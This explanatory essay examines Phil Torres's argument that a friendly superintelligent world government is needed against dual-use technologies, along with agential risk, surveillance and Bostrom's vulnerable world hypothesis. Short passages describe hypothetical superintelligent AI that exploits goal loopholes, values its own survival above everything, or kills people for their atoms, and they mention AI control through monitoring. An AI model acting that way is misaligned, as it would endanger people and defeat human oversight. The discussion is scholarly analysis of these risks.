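# Phil Torres on superintelligent government and the priority of the control problem

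## What does Torres's chapter argue?

In the 2018 book chapter *Superintelligence and the Future of Governance*, the philosopher Phil Torres asks how humanity could survive the spread of extremely destructive technologies. Torres argues that these technologies are coming within reach of individuals and small groups, and that states are losing the power to keep order as a result. The only plausible solution Torres sees is a world government run by a friendly superintelligence, meaning an artificial intelligence that is far more capable than any human and reliably acts in humanity's interest. Nobody yet knows how to make such a machine reliably friendly, and Torres concludes that the future of government gives people a new reason to put that problem first.

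Torres published the chapter as Phil Torres and now publishes as Émile P. Torres. In a podcast interview on the same themes, *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence*, the host introduced them as a visiting researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who had written several books and many articles on terrorism, emerging technologies and human extinction.

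Torres's chapter is number 24 of 28 in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018), edited by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The first eleven chapters reprint older pieces by well-known figures, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined some of the terms Torres uses. The other seventeen, including Torres's, were new. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who also contributed a chapter, wrote in *An essential collection on AI safety and security* (2018) that by mid-September the book had been out for "a month or two". The WorldCat library catalogue dates the e-book 2019, and some bibliographies give that year for the chapter. Häggström, who called the chapter "provocative and challenging", recalled that Torres had already discussed its argument in detail in autumn 2017, at a research programme on existential risk in Gothenburg.

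### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss in humanity's condition, so the term includes disasters that leave survivors. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) count AI risks as existential if they matter morally at least as much as extinction. Under either definition, a permanent worldwide tyranny could qualify even if nobody died of it, which is relevant here because the proposed remedy is itself a world government.

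Dual-use technology can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. Biotechnology is the usual example, since knowledge that helps a laboratory make a vaccine against a virus may also help someone make the virus more dangerous. Governments cannot ban such a technology without giving up its benefits, and many people have good reasons to learn it. Torres is concerned with what it enables nonstate actors to do, meaning individuals and groups that do not act for a government.

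The standard definition of superintelligence is Bostrom's, quoted in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016): a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. Because the definition requires this breadth, a program that beats every human at chess is not a superintelligence, and it could not govern anything.

Torres uses "the control problem" to mean the problem of ensuring that an AI of greater than human ability improves human well-being. Part of the difficulty is stating what one wants. A 2018 review of *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* on the blog Bayesian Investor gives an example from the physicist Max Tegmark's chapter in the same book. Programmers tell a machine to maximize the number of souls that reach heaven, and the machine then concludes that souls do not exist. The instruction does not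 specify what it should do next. A machine might also find a loophole in its goal that no human could have foreseen, or come to value its own survival above everything else. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* treats these as separate sources of danger.

Most researchers now call this problem alignment, and the word "control" has changed meaning. "AI control" today usually refers to measures that keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if its aims are bad, such as monitoring its actions and restricting its access. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay on steering civilization's long-term course, lists "control" separately from "value-alignment" and "corrigibility", a system's readiness to accept correction. The older sense of "control" also included choosing a machine's motives. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of Bostrom's reasoning about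 superintelligence, treats this as one of the methods of control, and the only one with a chance of averting a takeover.

Torres's argument relies on the wide sense. People can monitor and restrict an AI that works for them, but they could hardly do the same to one that governs them and is too powerful to resist. The outcome would therefore depend almost entirely on its motives.

The last borrowed term is the singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

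The concept of a singleton is broader than that of a world government. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. A government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies lay within its reach. A singleton also doesn't have to run everything. Bostrom allows that a superintelligent machine might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security and leaving people to pursue their own ends. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which each party acts sensibly on its own account but all of them end up worse off.

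Torres coined the term "supersingleton" for a singleton run by a friendly superintelligence. It would rest on what Torres calls a "post-singularity social contract". The singularity is the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and technological change moves beyond human control. A social contract is an agreement by which people accept a common authority in return for its protection. Bostrom had already included a friendly machine in a list of possible singletons. Torres adds the claim that humanity has no other plausible escape.

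### The argument in five steps

In the abstract, Torres sets out the reasoning in this order:

1. Dual-use technologies are giving nonstate actors unprecedented offensive power.
2. Some scholars answer that states should become a little "less liberal" and watch their citizens through large-scale surveillance.
3. The same spread of offensive power is weakening states' ability to enforce the law, so this answer relies on an institution that is itself in trouble.
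4. The only plausible escape, as things look now, is a supersingleton that rests on a post-singularity social contract.
5. The control problem therefore deserves priority.

The claim that nonstate actors are gaining power is empirical, and the claim that states are losing the ability to enforce their laws is mostly empirical too. Evidence about the cost of weapons, the skill they require and the record of police and intelligence services bears on both. The surveillance proposal belongs to political theory because it raises the question of how much liberty a state may take from its citizens in exchange for their safety. The case for a supersingleton is also political theory, though it relies on a forecast about what machines will be able to do. The last step is an inference about what people should work on.

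Torres's argument needs both empirical claims. If nonstate actors were gaining dangerous powers while states kept theirs, the argument would support only state surveillance, and the remaining dispute would be the familiar one about privacy and security. Torres argues that the same technologies that make stronger government necessary also make government weaker. The argument then depends on how much weaker. A state may lose some of its capacity to enforce the law and still be able to watch a few thousand laboratories, so Torres needs the decline to be severe to conclude that no arrangement among states will do.

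Torres argues for a supersingleton by eliminating the alternatives, so the argument depends on how complete the list of alternatives is. Torres qualifies it with "at least from our present vantage point", which leaves room for a remedy nobody has thought of yet. One alternative would be to scatter humanity across space so that no single attack could reach everyone. According to the Bayesian Investor reviewer, Torres opposes space colonization because it creates a risk of large-scale war.

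Even then, the weakness of existing states shows at most that the world needs a stronger authority, not that the authority should be a machine. Reviewing *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* for the Croatian journal *Međunarodne studije*, the political scientist Andro Pavuna (2019) took Torres's reason for preferring a machine to be that history has shown how power corrupts people. On Pavuna's reading, Torres would therefore leave complete surveillance and control to a friendly superintelligence. The Bayesian Investor reviewer likewise expected that the machine's methods would probably include mass surveillance. If these readings are right, Torres does not object to watching everyone, but disagrees with the scholars who want less liberal states because Torres thinks no human institution is fit to do the watching.

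Finally, Torres infers that the control problem should be a priority, and presents this as a "novel reason" for working on it. The usual reason is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might destroy humanity, which leaves open the option of never building one. Torres argues that if humanity needs a friendly superintelligence to protect it from its other technologies, then refusing to build one is also dangerous, and the control problem has to be solved even if every AI laboratory would agree to stop.

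Even if solving the control problem is necessary, it does not immediately follow that it should come first. Something necessary can still be a poor use of effort, for instance if it will arrive too late to help or if easier measures would do more for safety in the meantime. Torres has also made the argument more cautiously. In a comment on LessWrong, an internet forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place, the user philosophytorres restated the thesis of a paper, which the comment does not name. The thesis is that the more widespread the threat from people acting alone becomes, and with it the need for centralized surveillance, the more important it is to solve the control problem. Torres described this as an argument for the work of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied how to make advanced AI safe. This version makes the conclusion a matter of degree,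 so it could persuade a reader who does not believe that a supersingleton is the only escape.

### The "end of history"

The chapter's subtitle, "On Prioritizing the Control Problem at the End of History", alludes to the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who published the essay "The End of History?" in 1989 and expanded it into a book in 1992. Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy had no serious ideological rival left, because fascism had lost a world war and communism was collapsing. By "the end of history" he meant that liberal democracy might therefore be the final form of human government.

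The five steps are hard to reconcile with that thesis, because they begin with a proposal to make liberal states less liberal and end with a nonhuman ruler. A defender of Fukuyama could reply that a supersingleton might keep elections and civil liberties and only act to prevent catastrophes, as Bostrom's definition permits. But liberal democracy would then survive under the supersingleton's protection and would no longer be the highest authority in the world.

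### Early readers

Häggström's post referred readers who wanted an account of every chapter to Michaël Trazzi's LessWrong review, which summarized each one in a few lines. Trazzi took Torres's key claim to be that humanity needs to build an "enlightened despot", or friendly supersingleton, to keep state and nonstate actors from blowing up the world with dual-use technologies. Trazzi praised the diagrams and reported a change in their own view of the enlightened-despot scenario.

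Torres's abstract mentions only nonstate actors as the recipients of new offensive power, whereas Trazzi's summary also includes states among those the supersingleton must restrain. The addition is natural, since an authority that can disarm every terrorist can also disarm every army. It also affects how the chapter compares with the neighbouring one, in which Maurizio Tinnirello argues from international relations theory. Pavuna wrote that Torres concentrates on malicious individuals, while Tinnirello sees the greatest danger in rival powers that arm against one another.

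The other difference is in the word "despot". The phrase recalls eighteenth-century monarchs such as Frederick the Great of Prussia, who claimed absolute power and said they used it for their subjects' good. Torres uses the term "social contract", which suggests that the governed consent. The two descriptions are compatible if people consent at the start and cannot withdraw afterwards. Bostrom's definition suggests such an arrangement, because a singleton can defeat internal threats to its supremacy, and a population that wished to dismiss its ruler might well count as such a threat.

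Pavuna thought that most of the rest of the book contradicted the idea of handing so much power to a machine. The Bayesian Investor reviewer was more interested in how Torres arrives at the need for it, and traced the reasoning to "Moore's Law of Mad Science", a joke by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Yudkowsky was thinking mainly of destruction by the wrong kind of AI. According to the reviewer, Torres extends the idea to any weapon with which one person could cause human extinction, offers evidence that some people want to do so, and asks how small each such person's chance of getting the weapon would have to be for humanity to survive.

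## Who could cause a catastrophe with dual-use technology, and how likely is it?

A weapon that could kill everyone does no harm until someone uses it, on purpose or by accident. Torres argued in *Agential Risks* (2016), two years before the chapter, that researchers on existential risk had described the weapons in detail but written very little about who might use them. Torres calls the dangerous pairing of an agent with such a weapon an "agent-tool coupling". An agent is anything that can choose its own actions, including a machine. An agential risk is the risk posed by an agent who would cause an existential catastrophe with a powerful technology, whether intentionally or by mistake.

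Torres illustrates the point with two imaginary worlds. World X has many technologies that could each wipe out its inhabitants, but the inhabitants are peaceable and compassionate. World Y has only one such technology, but its inhabitants are warlike. Y is more likely to destroy itself, even though X would seem more dangerous if we counted only the weapons.

Peaceful people still have accidents, so X is not entirely safe. Torres therefore distinguishes "terror", meaning intended harm, from "error". *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* (2016) credits this distinction to the astronomer Martin Rees, among others. Torres thinks that far more agents could cause a catastrophe by mistake than would cause one deliberately. Even closely regulated laboratories make serious mistakes. A laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample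 with a dangerous strain of bird flu. Hobbyists working with microbes at home would have almost no oversight.

### The doomsday button

Torres asks who would cause a catastrophe on purpose if every citizen could reach a "doomsday button". If the button caused human extinction, Torres answers, anyone who chose to press it would have to be both suicidal and omnicidal, meaning that they place no value on their own survival and want every other human to die.

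Most violent groups would not want to destroy the world. Torres's *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could hardly have reclaimed Northern Ireland by destroying global society. Suicide bombers, too, usually expect the group they die for to survive.

The test is slightly too strict, as one of Torres's own examples shows. In 2010 James Lee, who wanted people to stop having children for the sake of the environment, took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington. Torres suggests that Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilized everyone. That button would end the species without killing anybody, so someone pressing it would not have to be suicidal or want anyone to die. The test also does not fit a machine, which could survive human extinction.

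Torres applies a looser standard to what the paper calls "stagnation risks", such as a permanent collapse of civilization. Someone could want to cripple civilization and still hope nobody gets hurt.

### Five types of agent

Torres lists five types of agent that might deliberately cause one of these outcomes. The first is superintelligence, which Torres classes as an agent rather than a tool because it would pursue its own goals. It might kill people without hating them, because it wants their atoms for something else. Torres adds that even a friendly superintelligence could make a fatal mistake.

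Idiosyncratic actors have private grievances. Torres's main example is the two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999. Torres believes they would have pressed a doomsday button, and suspects that this type has the most potential members. Ecoterrorists might want to wipe out humanity to help other species or, like the "Unabomber" Ted Kaczynski, only to bring down industrial civilization. Religious terrorists are most dangerous when they believe that the world must be destroyed to be saved. Torres includes rogue states only because they could cause stagnation. A state tries to survive, but a dictatorship that took over the whole world might never end.

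Writers on this subject mention Aum Shinrikyo more than any other religious group. This Japanese cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 12 people and, by the estimate Torres quotes, sickening up to 5,000. Torres describes the attack as an attempt to set off the apocalypse, but reports that Aum expected its own members to survive, so the cult did not want everyone dead. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer's interviews with Aum members after the attack. Juergensmeyer concluded that they expected outside powers to start a nuclear war, and hoped to rebuild the world afterwards and hold power in Japan. Aum is therefore good evidence that a wealthy apocalyptic group will use a chemical weapon, but poor evidence that such groups want human extinction.

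Some groups have wanted to destroy the rest of the world, and others have killed themselves, as 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult did in 1997. Torres concedes that no notable group has combined the two, and knows of no major sect that has called for everyone to die, including its own members, as a way of saving humanity.

Torres expects apocalyptic movements to become larger and more frequent because climate change and rapid technological change will put societies under stress. Population growth would also increase the number of extremists, even if their share of the population stayed constant. This forecast depends on what people believe, which is hard for outsiders to judge. FJehn cites Meggitt (2020), who warns that analysts apply the label "apocalyptic terrorism" too freely. Groups such as the Islamic State emphasize the end of the world when it helps them recruit and play it down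 at other times.

### How the list changed

Torres revised the list several times. The show notes for the 2019 interview with John Danaher, *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence*, mention "four types of agential risk/omnicidal terrorists" without naming them. These are most likely the four human types in two papers Torres published in 2018, which FJehn summarizes.

| Type of agent | February 2016 | August 2016 | December 2016 | 2018 |
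|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent or general AI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Idiosyncratic or suicidal actors | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ecoterrorists | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Apocalyptic or religious terrorists | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rogue states | no | yes | no | no |
| Negative utilitarians ("misguided moral actors") | no | no | yes | yes |
| Hostile extraterrestrials | no | no | no | yes |

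Rogue states were later removed from the list of possible perpetrators, and negative utilitarians were added. They believe that morality is only about reducing suffering, and some versions of the view imply that the best way to do that is to painlessly end all life. Torres's *Bulletin* article notes that the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out this consequence in 1958. Smart meant it as an objection to the theory, and hardly any negative utilitarians favour violence. However, FJehn connects a related ideology, "efilism", with the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, in which the attacker used a conventional weapon.

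The revised list is closer to the doomsday button test because its human members might want humanity or civilization to end. Torres's *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023) instead classifies actors by goal: killing much of the population, destroying civilization, starting a worldwide war, or causing extinction. An ecoterrorist could have any of these goals, and only extinction requires a weapon that reaches everyone.

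### The ratio of killers to killed

In *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019), an essay for the magazine *Nautilus*, Torres turned to attacks that can be disastrous without threatening the species. "Omniviolence" is the political scientist Daniel Deudney's word for what can happen when the ratio of killers to killed falls, so that very few people can kill very many.

Torres takes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which three people load ten million tiny armed drones into three trucks, program them to find human targets, and release them on New York City. If 10% of the drones each kill one person, a million people die, a ratio of 3 killers to 1,000,000 killed. The ratio at Columbine was 2 to 13, about fifty thousand times higher.

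Nobody has carried out such an attack. The scenario assumes that manufacturers already sell these drones by the million, as they sell guns, and that three people can buy ten million of them without anyone intervening. The ratio leaves out the people who designed and built the weapons. If the attackers had to build the drones themselves, they would need a large organization, which would be easier to detect.

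Still, the example matters for the chapter because these attackers don't need to be omnicidal. An ordinary political terrorist, whom the doomsday button test rules out, might want such a weapon. The claim that technology gives nonstate actors more offensive power can therefore be true even if nobody wants human extinction. In that case, the claim would support a prediction of severe disorder, and Torres would need a further argument to get from disorder to an existential catastrophe.

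### What wide access does to the odds

Torres also argues that a small risk per person becomes a large one when enough people have access. Torres calculates that if 500 people, or one in twenty million, each had a doomsday button and a 1% chance of pressing it by accident in any decade, civilization would have a 99% chance of collapsing within a decade.

The calculation works as follows. If each person causes a disaster in a given year with probability p, each avoids one with probability 1 − p. If n people act independently, the chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one disaster is

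1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 500 people each have a 1% chance per decade of causing a disaster, the formula gives a 99.3% chance of at least one disaster per decade. If 100 million people have access and each has a yearly chance p of 1 in 100 million, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63% a year. This result depends heavily on p, which nobody knows to within even a factor of a thousand. If p is ten times smaller, the yearly chance of disaster is about 9.5%, and if it is ten times larger, disaster is almost certain.

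People also differ in how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. When the individual chances are small, the total risk depends almost entirely on their sum, so 100 people with a 1% chance each are about as dangerous as the 100 million in the example. Nearly all of the risk could come from a few people, with everyone else's access adding little.

The assumption of independence matters just as much. Suppose Torres's 500 buttons can be set off only by a fault in one part they all share. Then either every button fails or none does, so the chance of disaster in a decade is 1% rather than 99%. Real dangers are probably somewhere between these extremes. For example, a published recipe would raise the risk from many people at once, while a new vaccine would lower it.

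The formula is useful mainly for showing what one would need to know. *How big are risks from non-state actors?* (rosehadshar, 2022) divides the problem into how many actors will be capable of causing mass harm and how many will be willing. Torres's typology is about willingness. Experiments are more informative about capability, at least in biology.

### Does AI help novices in a laboratory?

The largest public experiment is a randomized trial by the research group Active Site. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks that model the production of a virus. In one group, 76 people could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with some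 safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone, without instructions for the tasks.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, although this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight handicap and a substantial benefit.

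Test questions had suggested a much larger effect. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports a study in which novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice's help.

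Together these studies suggest that in 2025 AI could supply much of the knowledge but little of the practical skill. Hong and colleagues found that participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks.

The trial does not give a reliable estimate of today's danger. Much stronger models have appeared since mid-2025, and a real attacker could take more than eight weeks or start with some training. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to hide their work. Succeeding at these tasks is also not the same as making a weapon, let alone one that could kill everyone. Even without AI, about one novice in fifteen in the internet group finished the sequence.

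Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI in laboratory skill. The smaller increase in risk makes sense if novices account for only part of that risk. If they accounted for a quarter of it, for example, making them five times as dangerous would double the total.

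Outside biology, nonstate groups have already adopted some tools that only states used to have. *Emerging technologies and non state actors*, Thapliyal's article for the United Nations crime research institute, describes how the Islamic State turned improvised drones into effective weapons during the siege of Mosul and moved its propaganda and command systems to encrypted and anonymous networks. This supports Torres's claim that such groups are gaining offensive power. But the Islamic State controlled territory and had thousands of fighters at the time, so its example is weak evidence of what three people could do.

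### Obstacles and defences

A mass-casualty attack requires success at several separate tasks. FJehn describes a model of biological attacks by Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in which an attacker has to come up with a workable idea, implement and test it, avoid capture, and spread the weapon around the world. If, for illustration, an attacker had a 1 in 10 chance at each of these four stages, the chance of getting through all of them would be 1 in 10,000. Help with one stage leaves the others just as hard, but a tool that doubled the chance at every stage would make success sixteen times as likely. An AI system that only answers biology questions is therefore less worrying than one that can also help with planning, purchasing and concealment.

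Sandberg and Nelson conclude that powerful actors are the greater danger despite being fewer, because they have the resources to complete every stage. They acknowledge that this could change if technology made the stages much easier. FJehn also cites Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), who searched the literature and found no group with both the desire and the ability to destroy humanity.

FJehn therefore considers Torres's focus on individuals and small groups misplaced. The United States and Russia hold almost 90% of all nuclear weapons, and only a few companies can build the most advanced AI. These institutions can cause a catastrophe even if they don't want one. Torres partly accepted this criticism in 2023 and proposed combining the study of agential risk with Luke Kemp's work on "Agents of Doom", which is about who would bear the most responsibility for a global catastrophe. The risks from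 small groups and powerful institutions are also connected, because a small group is more likely to steal, buy or copy a dangerous technology than to invent it.

Torres admits in the *Nautilus* essay that emerging technologies may empower people less than expected, and that offensive technologies may lag behind defensive ones, which would make a successful attack very difficult. This is a large concession, because the yearly risk in the formula above stays about the same if ten times as many people gain access but defences make each of them a tenth as likely to succeed. Torres's conclusion therefore requires dangerous technology to spread faster than defences improve.

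Nobody can say in general which side will win, because the balance differs between technologies. A company that sells laboratory materials can refuse a suspicious order before anything happens, but a vaccine that arrives after an outbreak is too late for those who have already died. In 2016, Torres also suggested trying to change people themselves, for instance by using drugs or genetic modification to make them more empathetic. That might reduce terror, but Torres saw no link between good character and fewer accidents, and so also proposed making people more intelligent. These ideas are much more speculative than safer laboratories or better control of dangerous materials, which mostly rely on governments that can make and enforce rules.

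## Why does Torres think states and surveillance will fail?

Torres judges states by whether they can still keep people safe, a test that comes from the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes argued that people without a government would live in a "war of all against all", in constant fear of their neighbours. To escape it, they agree to trade some freedom for security. In the *Nautilus* essay, Torres describes the state as a neutral "referee" that intervenes in disputes, punishes thieves and murderers, and enforces contracts.

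Hobbes thought people needed a ruler partly because they are roughly equal in their power to hurt one another. He observed in *Leviathan* (1651) that even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of others. But for most of history an attacker had to get near the victim, so the same government usually had power over both. Torres thinks new technologies are removing this limit. If anyone can attack anyone else from anywhere, there may be no government with power over both the attacker and the victim.

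Torres takes an example from *The Future of Violence*, a book by Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum. A man in California tricked women and teenage girls into downloading malware, recorded them with it and blackmailed them. The FBI caught him, and he went to prison for six years. Wittes and Blum imagine the same man in Nigeria, because many countries are unable or unwilling to investigate online crime, prosecute the culprits or extradite them to the United States.

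The example shows that crime can cross borders more easily than the police can, but it doesn't show that states are getting weaker. The FBI solved the real case, and better police work and extradition could solve the imaginary one. A court can also punish a blackmailer afterwards and perhaps deter the next one, but the threat of punishment does little to deter mass murderers who expect to die, and nobody could punish someone who had killed everyone. A state would have to stop such people before they acted, which is why Torres turns to surveillance.

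It is also unclear how badly a state must fail before the bargain breaks down. Hobbes held that subjects owe obedience only as long as their ruler can protect them, but no state has ever prevented every murder, and people still have a reason to keep an imperfect state if they would be less safe without one. Torres's argument requires a steep decline in the state's ability to protect people, which Torres writes in *Nautilus* has already begun. The economist Robin Hanson doubted a closely related claim in the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). Many people in technology were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs or computer hacking, but Hanson had yet to see anyone produce a data series that showed such a trend. A new weapon could still change things suddenly, so the lack of a trend is only weak evidence of safety. Still, without such data, the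 decline of the state is a forecast rather than an established fact.

### The proposal to make states "less liberal"

Torres attributes the surveillance proposal to "some scholars". They probably include the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, whose 2012 book *Unfit for the Future* argues that human morality evolved for small groups and cannot cope with modern technology. According to Crompton's (2014) review of the book, they think liberal democracies are especially vulnerable because dangerous knowledge spreads widely and is hard to monitor. Such states would need stronger security, which would weaken their citizens' right to privacy.

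In an article drawn from the book, also called *Unfit for the future*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) begin by observing that it is easier to kill than to save a life. Science has increased people's power to do both, but their power to harm has grown more. In response to the idea that democracy is the end of history, they say it seems more likely to end history in another sense, by failing to prevent environmental destruction and the wars that could follow. Surveillance is part of their view, but their main remedy is to make people more moral through education and perhaps drugs or genetic modification.

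In *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu defend surveillance by denying that anyone has a moral right to privacy, which they define as a right that other people not acquire certain true beliefs about you. They ask the reader to imagine a God who knows everything and is morally perfect. If merely knowing private facts violated people's rights, such a God would be a contradiction, but the idea seems consistent. They conclude that surveillance wrongs people only through how someone obtains or uses the information. The law may still protect privacy for the common good. For example, a ban on stalking is justified because a person who follows someone for a long time is probably planning something the victim would not agree to.

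The example of God does little to justify government surveillance because a government, unlike God, must rely on cameras, informants and fallible officials who could misuse what they learn. Even if Persson and Savulescu are right about the moral right to privacy, we would still need to know how officials would behave.

A less liberal state might also be worse at catching terrorists. Lever's *Democracy, Privacy and Security* treats democracy as a resource for counterterrorism as well as a limit on it. For example, people may be more willing to report a worrying relative to police they trust. If surveillance destroyed that trust, officials would get more information from cameras but less from the public.

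### The trouble with watching everyone

Police who may watch only people they already suspect will probably miss an attacker who has never attracted attention. Watching everyone closely enough to find that attacker would also give them the means to blackmail opponents and suppress dissent. A weakened state might do either kind of surveillance badly, because it could lack the staff to run a large system and the skill to keep hackers out.

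However, Torres also quotes Bostrom's remark that cheaper cameras and data storage, together with better AI analysis, may soon make it affordable to watch everyone. The state could therefore become better at finding attackers even as they become more dangerous. Torres's argument requires the growing danger to outweigh the improvement in surveillance.

Even a capable state would have trouble with false positives, which Torres discussed in the 2019 interview *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence*. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning an attack, and that a test correctly classifies 99.9% of attackers and 99.9% of everyone else. The results would look like this:

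| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 999 | 1 |
| Everyone else | about 8 million | about 7.992 billion |

Only about 1 flagged person in 8,000 would be an attacker, because there are so many innocent people that even a very accurate test would produce millions of false alarms.

This would be intolerable if the police arrested everyone the test flagged, but they could investigate further instead. A second test that was equally accurate and made its mistakes independently would leave about 8,000 innocent people and 998 attackers under suspicion, so about 1 in 9 suspects would be guilty. Human reviewers could do some of this work. If the first test ran every day and each alarm took ten minutes to review, the world would need about 170,000 reviewers working eight hours a day, which is fewer people than many countries have in their armies.

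The missed attackers are harder to deal with. The first test misses one attacker on average, and has a 63% chance of missing at least one if its errors are independent. The second test, given to people the first has flagged, would wrongly clear about one more. Officials could make the tests more sensitive, but only by accepting more false alarms. Missing one attacker in a thousand would be an excellent record against ordinary crime, but not if that one could kill everyone. The danger is smaller if most attackers would fail anyway, as the many obstacles to a biological attack suggest.

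### Should people be able to watch back?

In the interview, Torres argues that mass surveillance must be asymmetrical, meaning that the authorities can watch the public but the public cannot watch them in the same way. One practical reason is that if everyone could see everything, an attacker could find out where the police were looking, or copy the methods of a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, which is knowledge that surveillance is supposed to contain.

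The science-fiction writer David Brin makes the opposing case in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagines two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can see them and also look through cameras inside police headquarters. Brin prefers the second city because its citizens can catch officials who abuse their power. Mutual transparency would also give a weakened state millions of extra observers.

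But most of those observers would not recognize a dangerous experiment if they saw one, and an attacker needs only a brief advantage. The case for asymmetry is therefore strong for technical secrets and current investigations, but much weaker for the conduct of officials. Torres's worry about attackers doesn't require an unaccountable secret police force. Courts and independent inspectors could examine how officials use the system, and the public could learn how many people officials had searched or arrested, without anyone revealing how to make a virus.

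### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known discussion of universal surveillance, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), appeared in *Global Policy* a year after Torres's chapter. Bostrom considers technologies that could destabilize civilization, such as biology tools that would let anyone with basic training kill millions. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition".

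The world is roughly in that condition today. States cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve its hardest coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization if they could. By "devastation" Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade, so civilization could be devastated without an existential catastrophe.

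In *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), Bostrom and van der Merwe compare inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white or grey, but a black ball would be a technology that invariably destroys the civilization that invents it. They give the example of "easy nukes", an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A small fraction of people, whom they call the "apocalyptic residual", would use such a bomb.

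Black balls could also endanger the world through people with ordinary motives. If a new weapon let a country destroy its enemy without risking retaliation, each side might attack for fear that the other would attack first. If the climate were far more sensitive to carbon emissions, drivers and electricity users could together ruin civilization. Torres focuses on dangers like easy nukes.

Bostrom and van der Merwe see two ways to make the world safe in general: preventive policing good enough to stop any individual or small group, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. They think giving up technological development would be unrealistic and enormously harmful, and changing human nature would be very difficult. Some black balls would require only better policing or only better governance, while others would require both. A world government, a dominant country or a very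 reliable system of cooperation among states could provide the governance.

They describe a "high-tech panopticon" to show what extreme policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and computers analyse the recordings in real time. If something looks suspicious, a human "freedom officer" reviews it and can question the wearer or send a police unit. The system could hide faces and names until an investigation needed them, and both AI tools and people could monitor the officers. They expect that, after a few cities were destroyed, the public might accept imprisoning even 100 innocent people for every real plotter. In the example above, a single test could achieve that ratio only if it wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 80,000 innocent people.

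Neither paper by Bostrom claims that the world needs this system now. Bostrom and van der Merwe regard the hypothesis as an open question, although they think it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Nautilus*, Torres leaves out the condition and reports that Bostrom considers universal surveillance the "only way" to defend against a global catastrophe. A commenter on Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* corrected a similar interpretation, pointing out that Bostrom considers mass surveillance necessary only for certain dangers, such as a pathogen that could kill billions after a single malicious use. The strength of the general case for surveillance and global governance depends on how probable the hypothesis is.

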